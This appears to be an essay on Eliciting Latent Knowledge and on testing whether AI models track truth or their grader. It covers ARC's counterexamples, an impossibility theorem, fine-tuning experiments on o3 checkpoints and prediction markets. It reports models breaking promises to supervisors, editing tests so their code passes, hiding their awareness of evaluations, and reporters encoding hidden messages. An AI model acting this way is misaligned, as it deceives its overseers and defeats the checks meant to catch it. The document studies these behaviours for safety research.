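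Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor represents every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects, including the glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally. A square whose count stays at five for 100 steps may contain a glider or a boat, a five-cell pattern that stays still. The direct translator looks for the glider's pattern among the cells. The human simulator reports the probability that a person would give to a glider after seeing only the count.

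In this example, anyone who knows the rules can write down the correct mapping. In general nobody can, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what it should do, or even why it should exist. Their reason for hope is a thought experiment in which aliens give us the code that simulates our universe and let us watch it run. Discovering those rules on our own might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we might need only a few years to find the part of the simulation that corresponds to a chair, and the match might be obvious once we saw it. Developers would still need to turn that sense of obviousness into something they could train on, and asking only for a mapping whose answers look right to people would not rule out the human simulator.

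*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which proves a limit on what training can guarantee, avoids the issue by assuming that the developers and the AI use the same variables.

### Is there a real answer to report?

If the predictor has no variable for diamonds, it may not be clear what an honest answer would be. Many mappings from its internal states to human words fit all the training labels but give different answers in new cases. Calling one of them the model's real belief seems to assume that there is a fact about which mapping is correct, and there may not be one.

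Christiano and colleagues reply that they need only "narrow" elicitation, which means getting answers to ordinary questions in cases where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. They don't need the AI to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts. For instance, an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields may not treat a chair as a single object that persists. It should still answer yes if someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false. That explanation would also be false if someone had replaced the chair's parts one at a time, even though philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair.

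The same approach works, less neatly, for mistaken concepts. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should report miasma, because that is the human word for whatever causes such outbreaks. It shouldn't report miasma if a terrorist has poisoned the guests, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues concede that people's idea of miasma is too vague to give a convincing counterexample to any training method.

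Christiano and colleagues treat the word "know" in a similar way. They have no formal definition, but they list signs that together make a clear case of knowing. In the vault, for example, some feature of the predictor's computation should track whether the diamond is there, and the predictor should make better predictions because of it. In the perfect-fake case, the predictor predicts the footage correctly because it has represented the swap, so it is hard to deny that it knows about the swap. This answers the objection for every counterexample described above, since the human simulator gives wrong answers even to the plainest questions. It wouldn't settle an argument about a reporter that failed only in unclear cases, but they would regard getting to such a reporter as significant progress.

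It is less clear whether narrow answers are enough to make a powerful AI safe. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about an AI that learns from a limited set of factual answers how to extend human concepts safely to new situations. If doing this safely requires an understanding of human values, it is hard to see where the AI would get it, because the questions were chosen to be purely factual. Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid needing that understanding, because people can work out the harder questions about values later if an AI can keep them safe and give them time to think.

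They acknowledge a gap in that plan. Someone might watch a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and decide five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow questions about whether they are alive, healthy and fed would all get reassuring, truthful answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with others in which the person saw a different advertisement. If the person cares about paperclips in only one of these futures, the AI shouldn't treat that preference as their considered view. But this requires the AI to answer questions about events that never happened, which may be a separate unsolved problem.

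In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way to protect the diamond without translating the predictor's concepts. Developers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings produce that prediction. The explanation might be that light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still held. The explanation would fail if a thief had swapped in a fake, even one that matched the diamond atom for atom, since the arrangement would look stable only because of the thief's careful work. But the proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have.

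ARC's work still centres on finding such explanations. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about resuming leadership of the organisation, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the second includes a deadline and covers a different set of goals. He thinks it very likely that a network's behaviour can be explained in principle, but he gives a below 50% chance that finding the explanations is practical.

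## Can any training scheme rule out the human simulator?

Better labels alone can't separate the direct translator, which reports the network's own beliefs, from the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties on how a reporter works, as well as on what it answers. Training would minimise

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

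where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, their losses are equal and the one with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is. If some labels are predictably wrong, the penalty also has to outweigh the simulator's advantage on those questions.

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to every penalty they tried, though some of the counterexamples are much weaker than others.

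### Penalising complexity and computation

A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, even to answer a single question, while a direct translator only needs to encode how the predictor represents each human concept. Penalising complexity might therefore favour the translator. This is especially so if developers train a separate reporter for each narrow type of question, because a reporter that only locates diamonds, for example, needs very few concepts.

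But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's grows as the predictor's model becomes larger and less like ours. If the predictor represents physical fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to identify atoms from the fields, then molecules, then solid objects. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The simulator stores rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly than the patterns, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

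A penalty on computation time can fail for a similar reason, but the counterexample is less convincing. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, so it might be faster than the human simulator on hard enough training questions, however large the predictor was. It isn't clear that such questions exist. Decrypting a message is extremely hard, for example, but the predictor probably can't do it either, so the translator would have no decryption to reuse. Christiano and colleagues left the search for better questions open and thought it much more promising than their earlier ideas.

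### Penalising reliance on what a person can see

The human simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator can use facts that the predictor computes while producing it. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation that went into what it reads.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because the rip changes what a viewer believes.

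Sometimes, though, the viewer's belief is settled first. A more careful robber might rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can infer that no viewer will believe the diamond is gone, although the robber may still call off the theft. A reporter can save computation by answering "the diamond is safe" as soon as it establishes either that this is true or that a person will believe it. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favors reporters that use it.

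Training could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalize a simulator, which works with any predictor that outputs footage, but not a translator, which depends on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and answering with nonsense if it isn't. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, and even a huge predictor can be simple to describe, for example if its billions of cells follow the same few rules.

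### Rewarding consistent answers

A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but form a strange pattern together. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. A person who doesn't understand the trick gives each outcome a 1% chance.

The diamond then looks safe about half the time, and a person who sees this finds tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations. Over all these plans, the simulator gives each a 25% chance but almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator gives tampering a 49% chance and a safe diamond a 1% chance, and reports both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for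 independent events. Developers could penalise the simulator for reporting both too rarely, without knowing what had happened in any single case.

The counterexample is a simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the check. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice as large as the person's might reveal many of the same mistakes, and if the predictor is a trillion times as large as the person's model, running that model takes almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage.

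### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to withstand every counterexample published by then. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the winning ideas, though some of these counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions.

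One group of proposals would have rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two plans produce the same footage but only one loses the diamond, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person watching the footage would give theft a 5% chance, the reporter can report a theft in an arbitrary 5% of cases. Its answers then vary with the state but contain no information about real thefts.

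Other entrants proposed looking for a model of human reasoning inside the reporter, for instance by testing whether another network could use the reporter's activations to predict people's behaviour. This fails if the simulator is obfuscated, meaning its workings are too scrambled for anything else to use. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but it could still be simpler than a translator.

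Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts up the fake screen faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames of video. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the last two thefts are nearly identical. Developers could penalise such jumps if they could tell when two situations are nearly identical. The obvious method is to compare the predictor's internal states, but if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on meaning, and an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

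Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal would use the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that altered one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and check whether the other answers changed sensibly. A bad reporter could pass by monitoring one small part of the state, treating any change there as a code for which experiment was under way, and giving the answers a person would expect.

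Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that the reporter would continue the series to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate one very careful judge who still misses some tampering. Tagging each label with the judge who gave it would force the reporter to reproduce each judge's mistakes, but the reporter could still give bad answers when the tag describes a judge who never existed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a more recent method, attaches descriptions of the judging process to the training data. A related objection is that the descriptions will be imperfect and the model will generalise the imperfections. The paper argues that a model is likely to treat a description as true to some extent, because the description only has to make the model more confident about something it was unsure of. That seems plausible, but it doesn't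 guarantee honest answers under a judge stronger than any in the training data.

Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, even after adding a scrambler or a dice roll. They don't show how often that would be true of real networks.

### The knowledge bottleneck

Sixteen of the prize-winning entries proposed training a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar's version puts a bottleneck inside the predictor. One part of the network receives the early footage and the planned actions and infers what will happen. A second part has to predict the later footage, but can only learn the first part's conclusions by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. Developers train the whole system to predict footage. They also train the reporter on questions that people have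 answered, so that it keeps using words in their usual sense.

This gives honest answers a use during training. Suppose the fake screen is going to rip an hour after the theft. If the reporter says that the camera is working and the diamond is safe, the second part of the network will predict uneventful footage and miss the rip. If the reporter describes the screen, the second part has a chance of predicting the rip. A simulator that leaves out everything a person wouldn't notice therefore makes the predictions worse.

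The reporter can also pass on information without being honest. It could encode messages in its choice of synonyms or word order, which developers could discourage by penalising long or unpredictable answers. It is harder to stop the reporter from encoding messages in the content of its answers. With 30 yes-or-no questions that no person can check, the answers can encode any one of about a billion messages. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of questions about the dark side of the moon, which are irrelevant to the vault. Developers could avoid those questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage will leave some relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered. The organisers weren't sure that a network could encode information this way efficiently while keeping its answers consistent, and counted it as an extra pessimistic assumption.

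The bottleneck has two other drawbacks. Restricting the second part to human language may make its predictions worse, especially if the first part's concepts have no human equivalents, and developers may then prefer a network without the restriction. The bottleneck also does not directly reward reporting a theft that never affects the footage, so developers would have to hope that honesty learned in other cases carried over to a perfect fake.

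Rewarding answers that help a person predict the footage would be worse. The human simulator already has access to the predicted footage, so it can describe a world in which that footage is exactly what a person would expect.

### A theorem about training on behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proved a limit on what feedback can guarantee. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its score. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

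In the main example, an AI weather reporter reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers don't measure it directly, so the causal diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score. The developers can only reward answers about sunshine according to what they infer about it.

The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The two properties coincide when an agent has enough information and a good enough model of the world.

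An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest expected score under every change in conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, but the developers check answers against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops answering "no wind" and infers the wind from other evidence.

The first result applies when the judge makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. In those cases, every agent that is robustly capable in training gives the judge's answer, for the same reason that a forecaster does best by predicting the verdict.

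The second result assumes that every verdict in training is correct, but that the judge would make mistakes under some other conditions. For example, suppose the developers judge sunshine by temperature and assume that any day above 18°C is sunny. In the paper's training climate, the temperature averages 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, so such days are rare, and we can suppose that the rule always works. In a hotter country with an average of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C, about 69% of days are above 18°C, and many of them may be cloudy. The proof has four steps:

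1. Define one goal as giving the most probable true answer and another as matching the judge. In training the judge is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. Consider an agent that matches the judge as well as possible under all conditions. By step 1, it also gets the best possible score in training.
3. Assume that the training method is indifferent between agents with the best possible score, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It could then produce this one.
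4. In the hotter country, this agent answers "sunny" on warm, cloudy days, even when it considers cloud more probable.

Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem is narrower because it assumes indifference in step 3, meaning that training could produce any agent with a perfect score. Given that assumption, the proof only has to show that a simulator is one of those agents. A training algorithm that reliably found the honest agent first would not be indifferent, even if its feedback depended only on behaviour, so the theorem would not apply to it. Penalties on complexity or computation are attempts to make training favour the honest agent in this way, and the theorem doesn't show that they must fail.

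The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator. Its conclusion would hold for a method that produced one once in a million runs or nearly every time. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a network's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on those states as future work. It does show that perfect verdicts alone are not enough reason to expect a training method to produce honesty.

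The paper also explains why payment schemes for honest reports don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object, but developers want a model to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody rewards it for honest answers.

### Is honesty the simpler thing to learn?

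The counterexamples would matter much less if training tended to produce honest reporters anyway. According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about aligning AI in practice seem to expect this. They think a model that learns to answer easy questions honestly will probably do the same on hard ones, and that the mismatch of concepts that causes trouble in the Game of Life will never really arise.

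Some machine-learning researchers hold a related view, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates. Three of the prizes went to proposals that tried to make this happen by training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next. Suppose, for example, that adapting a translator to a slightly better predictor takes 50 bits of description, while switching to a human simulator takes 1,000. Training would keep the translator at every step, even though the adaptations would eventually add up to far more than 1,000 bits.

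The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking gliders and later begin to track individual cells, at first giving the new method very little weight. If translating the new representation takes 5,000 bits, the penalty favours adding a simulator for that part. The reporter is then honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulates a person for the rest. Developers who had tested its honesty early in training might not notice the change.

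Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then correctly stated whether its answer had been true. They then gave both the original and fine-tuned models longer tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told them to keep the objective confidential. When asked about secret objectives, the original model never admitted having one, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did and made false confessions at most 1% of the time.

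They also tested whether this depended on the model's beliefs or on the truth, using hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to say that its wrong answers were false, its honesty about secret objectives mostly disappeared, but much of it came back when they trained the model to say that those answers were true, as it believed. This suggests that a model can learn a general habit of saying what it believes from a few hundred examples, and that correct labels can weaken that habit if the judge knows more than the model.

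But the experiment tests a much easier problem than ELK. The secret objective was written in plain English in the model's instructions, so the model didn't have to translate anything, and simulating a person who had read the instructions would have produced the same confession. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request, from 72% of the time to 61%. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, so this disobedience may explain part of the effect, though Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

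If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any reporter's output indicated that someone had tampered with the sensors. For each problem, only one reporter would need to be honest. Some prize entrants proposed instead selecting reporters that agree with the majority, but this could remove the honest ones if most were simulators. Rejecting a plan because of a single alarm would not work reliably if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. Christiano and colleagues thought their approach could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large networks that run internal planning or learning processes.

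## Can behaviour alone show that a forecaster or model is tracking the judge?

No known training method guarantees an honest model, so developers need to be able to tell after training whether a model is tracking the truth or the judge. Behaviour can show this only where the two strategies give different answers, which happens when the judge's verdict is wrong, or when the judge changes and the truth stays the same.

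Wrong verdicts are harder to use because the tester has to know the truth and needs some reason to think that the model knows it too. Otherwise, a false answer that matches the verdict may be a sincere mistake. Changing the judge requires neither. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, on the same evidence, a strict resolver would rule yes with probability 54.5% and a lenient one with probability 90%. The forecaster reports 60% under the strict resolver and 80% under the lenient one. The report moves by 20 points while the probability of a yes verdict moves by 35.5, which is 56% as far as a pure judge-predictor's report would move.

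In ELK, a tester could leave the vault as it is and add a camera to the labeller's view. If the reporter's answer then switches from "safe" to "stolen", the reporter was tracking the labeller's belief rather than the diamond. But testers can only add views they know how to add, and a reporter that already simulates the best-informed viewer would give the same answer with or without the extra camera.

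### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or guess that it is part of a test. They instead fine-tune the model on invented documents so that it treats the preferences as fact. The procedure has five steps:

1. They pick a matter of style that comes up constantly in programming and has no right answer, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension.
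2. They describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another world with the preferences the other way round.
3. A language model expands each description into about 9,200 articles, memos, transcripts and other documents, half of them about each party. The documents cover what the parties want but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
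4. They train one copy of the model on each world.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses comprehensions.

If the copy from the first world uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the other copy in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would produce a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would produce no gap. Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to average results over many tasks, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

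The second party is there to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns that graders reward comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early trials with only one party per world, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and changed its style. Making the parties disagree prevents that inference.

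Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the result shows that a small gap can indicate the wrong party.

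### What the test found in o3 and in models that cheat

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering three style choices, both directions, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because a model has little reason to follow a fictional European rule on loops.

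During training, the gap in the grader's favour grew against each of the other three parties, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The increase was clear on short exercises but uncertain on some other task sets, including one of realistic programming problems.

Loops and quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another had learned the reverse. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint,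 the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript, chosen for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run unit tests, wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead.

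The 9% matters as much as the 87%. When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise less often than the early one. A tester who saw only that version of the task would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The researchers also tested two models from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that checked their code. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. This difference fits Redwood's earlier impression that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't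 explain why these models also changed their programming style.

### Other explanations for the rise

Later o3 checkpoints mentioned the invented facts more often in their reasoning, so they may have followed the grader more only because they recalled its preferences more often. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers where the model recalled at least one party's preference correctly and none incorrectly. This left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten sets of tasks, but the overall rise in following the grader remained, as it did when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly.

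A model that misreports a preference may still be able to recall it. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly reported what EU law preferred only 27% of the time after learning that the two disagreed. In some of the wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's. When the researchers retrained it on the same documents about EU law without the competing ones, it was right every time.

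Højmark and colleagues suggest, but haven't run, another control that would set the grader against something closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide. Without it, we can't rule out that later checkpoints follow the grader partly because they associate graders with code. Later checkpoints also followed the grader more in scenarios about ethical conflicts, which counts against this explanation, though those tasks also involved writing code.

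The evidence of a rise comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words may also change more than the intended belief. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the training had not instilled the belief.

### The same event under different resolvers

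Nobody can fine-tune traders, but platforms often list the same event and resolve it under different rules. If traders on both platforms hold the same beliefs about the event, a difference in price could reflect how they expect the resolvers to decide.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms, using a language model to match wording, rules and deadlines. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract elsewhere. Even for the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the point where nobody could profit from the difference after costs.

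The 2024 US presidential election shows why such gaps are hard to interpret. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on news networks calling the race, and Kalshi's depended on the inauguration. The two prices differed by about 3 cents on average before election night, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. A candidate might be declared the winner by the networks and still not take office, but is very unlikely to take office without that declaration. If the rules were the only difference, "Yes" should have cost at least as much on Polymarket as on Kalshi.

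But the guaranteed profit that Gebele and Matthes describe comes from buying "Yes" on Polymarket and "No" on Kalshi, which works only when "Yes" is cheaper on Polymarket than on Kalshi. The rules would make "Yes" more expensive on Polymarket.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps mainly to obstacles to trading. Someone who holds offsetting shares on two platforms can't cancel them against each other, so the money stays tied up until the contracts resolve. The platforms also serve partly different groups of traders. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists further differences that could affect prices, including position limits and Kalshi's standard fee, which peaks at 1.75 cents for a share priced at 50 cents. Gebele and Matthes subtracted estimated trading costs, but someone who simply compared prices could mistake the fee for a disagreement.

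Sometimes the contracts are about different facts. Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the language model and a human checker missed the difference. A price gap between these contracts may reflect accurate forecasts of the temperature in two places.

Comparing average prices across all of each platform's contracts would be worse still. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), a comparison of how Polymarket and Kalshi settle contracts, warns that such averages can't replace evidence from matched events. Matched events may also be unrepresentative, because both platforms could be more likely to list an event if it is prominent or has a good source.

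### Pairing a contract on the event with one on the ruling

A cleaner test would put two contracts on one platform, where the same traders face the same fees and restrictions. The ordinary contract would pay according to the resolver's verdict. The other would pay according to the event itself, as established by, say, an expert panel with six months to investigate. If the panel is always right, the prices are r and q, and the difference between them is

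r − q = P(the resolver wrongly rules yes) − P(the resolver wrongly rules no).

Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If traders expect 4% of verdicts to be a wrong yes and 4% to be a wrong no, the two contracts cost the same despite an expected error rate of 8%. A third contract, paying $1 if the resolver and the panel disagree, would cost 8 cents, reflecting the total of both kinds of error.

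In the Strategy case, a contract on the sale itself would presumably have stayed close to $1 while the real one fell below 1 cent. Paired contracts could also help distinguish between traders. Someone good at forecasting events should make money on the panel's contract, whereas knowing the resolver's habits would help only with the ordinary one. The platform would need to pay out both contracts on the same date, because a longer wait would lower the price of the panel's contract.

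The panel is also a judge, so the pair measures how far traders expect the resolver's decision to differ from the panel's. That is useful if the panel has better evidence and more time, but it would not settle a dispute about what the question meant.

Ordinary trading records don't distinguish skill at predicting events from skill at predicting rulings, and Nechepurenko knew of no diagnostic that does. One contract asked whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30. After a US rescue operation there on April 3, the price of "Yes" fell almost to zero because traders thought a rescue didn't count, but UMA's voters resolved the contract as "Yes". A test based on profits would count the people who bought "No" as unskilled, although they knew what had happened and were wrong only about the ruling.

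Researchers can partly test whether a market is tracking the judge by dating events from independent reports, then checking whether the price moved with the news or with the ruling. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) had a language model search the web twice for the earliest report that met each contract's rules, with a third search to settle disagreements. They dropped events whose dates still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, which left 208 geopolitical events. Within about two minutes of the report, the price typically reached 95 cents and stayed above 90 from then on. For these events, traders treated the news as decisive and didn't wait for a ruling.

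The choice of date can reverse a result. Nechepurenko estimated how much of the Iran contract's total price movement came before the public knew about the event. The estimate was 11% using the date of the news report, but −33% using a time one hour before the contract resolved, meaning the price had moved away from the eventual outcome. News reports are also imperfect markers of when the public knew, since social media posts or official hints may come first.

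Fan and colleagues' dates reproduce Polymarket's verdicts for 98% of the contracts linked to these events. This doesn't mean that Polymarket's resolver is right 98% of the time, because they chose events from contracts that had resolved as "Yes" and that a single report could settle. That leaves out the vague questions on which traders have most reason to study the resolver.

### Consistency checks

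Some forecasts concern events that are years away, so nobody can score them yet. Researchers can still look for contradictions between them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices offered by an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone and adjusts its prices by a formula. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to the event not happening, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

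−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. A forecaster who says 60% and 50% offers a guaranteed profit of 1.02 cents, just over the 1-cent threshold for failing the check.

A forecaster who predicts the judge will usually pass consistency checks, because verdicts, like facts, are usually consistent with one another. In the Strategy series, the contract for May resolved as "No" and those for June and December resolved as "Yes". A resolver would have issued the same verdicts if Strategy had first sold bitcoin in June, so they are consistent. A forecaster who gave all three verdicts a high probability would have passed every check, whichever reading of the May contract was right.

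Real market prices usually pass this kind of check. A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline, because it also pays out if the event happens by the earlier deadline. Fan and colleagues grouped contracts that asked the same question with different deadlines, and recorded each group's prices once a day. A contract with a later deadline was more than 2 cents cheaper than one with an earlier deadline in only 0.6% of these records. This suggests competent trading, but traders could produce the same pattern whether they were forecasting events or how the judge would rule on them.

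The check does catch a judge-predictor if the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 40% of true claims and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a claim would put the chance of a yes verdict at 54.5% for that claim and 10.5% for its opposite. These add up to only 65%, so someone betting against the forecaster could make a guaranteed profit of about 17 cents. The forecaster could pass the check by predicting one verdict and subtracting that probability from 100% to get the other, but the second answer would then score worse with this judge. An honest forecaster can also fail through carelessness, so a contradiction doesn't prove that a forecaster is modelling the judge.

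### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a behavioural test may give whatever answer it thinks the testers want, so the testers become another judge. Højmark and colleagues saw this in the version of their test that put the conflicting preferences in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer would look like loyalty to users even though the model was trying to please a grader.

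Adding one line to the prompt reversed the preference of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training. With the conflict in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. After the researchers added a line labelling the task a "subtle bug", which tends to make models reason about being tested, it leaned slightly against the grader in both comparisons. In another transcript, the model wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

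The prompt version also did not show reward-seeking rising during o3's training. Højmark and colleagues trust the version with invented documents more, partly because it showed the increase they expected. That reasoning is a little circular, though o3's written reasoning about graders also grew, which gives their expectation some independent support. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which may have shrunk its gaps in the prompt version. Still, the evidence that reward-seeking grew would be stronger if both versions had shown it.

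Invented documents remove the most obvious clue, because the task itself no longer mentions any conflict. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the facts were false. They found one case, in which a cheating model wondered whether the information about grading was "a red herring", but the search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

Models often don't disclose that they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures make an earlier result from the institute harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues,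 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preview may have suspected tests less often, or it may just have mentioned its suspicions less often.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

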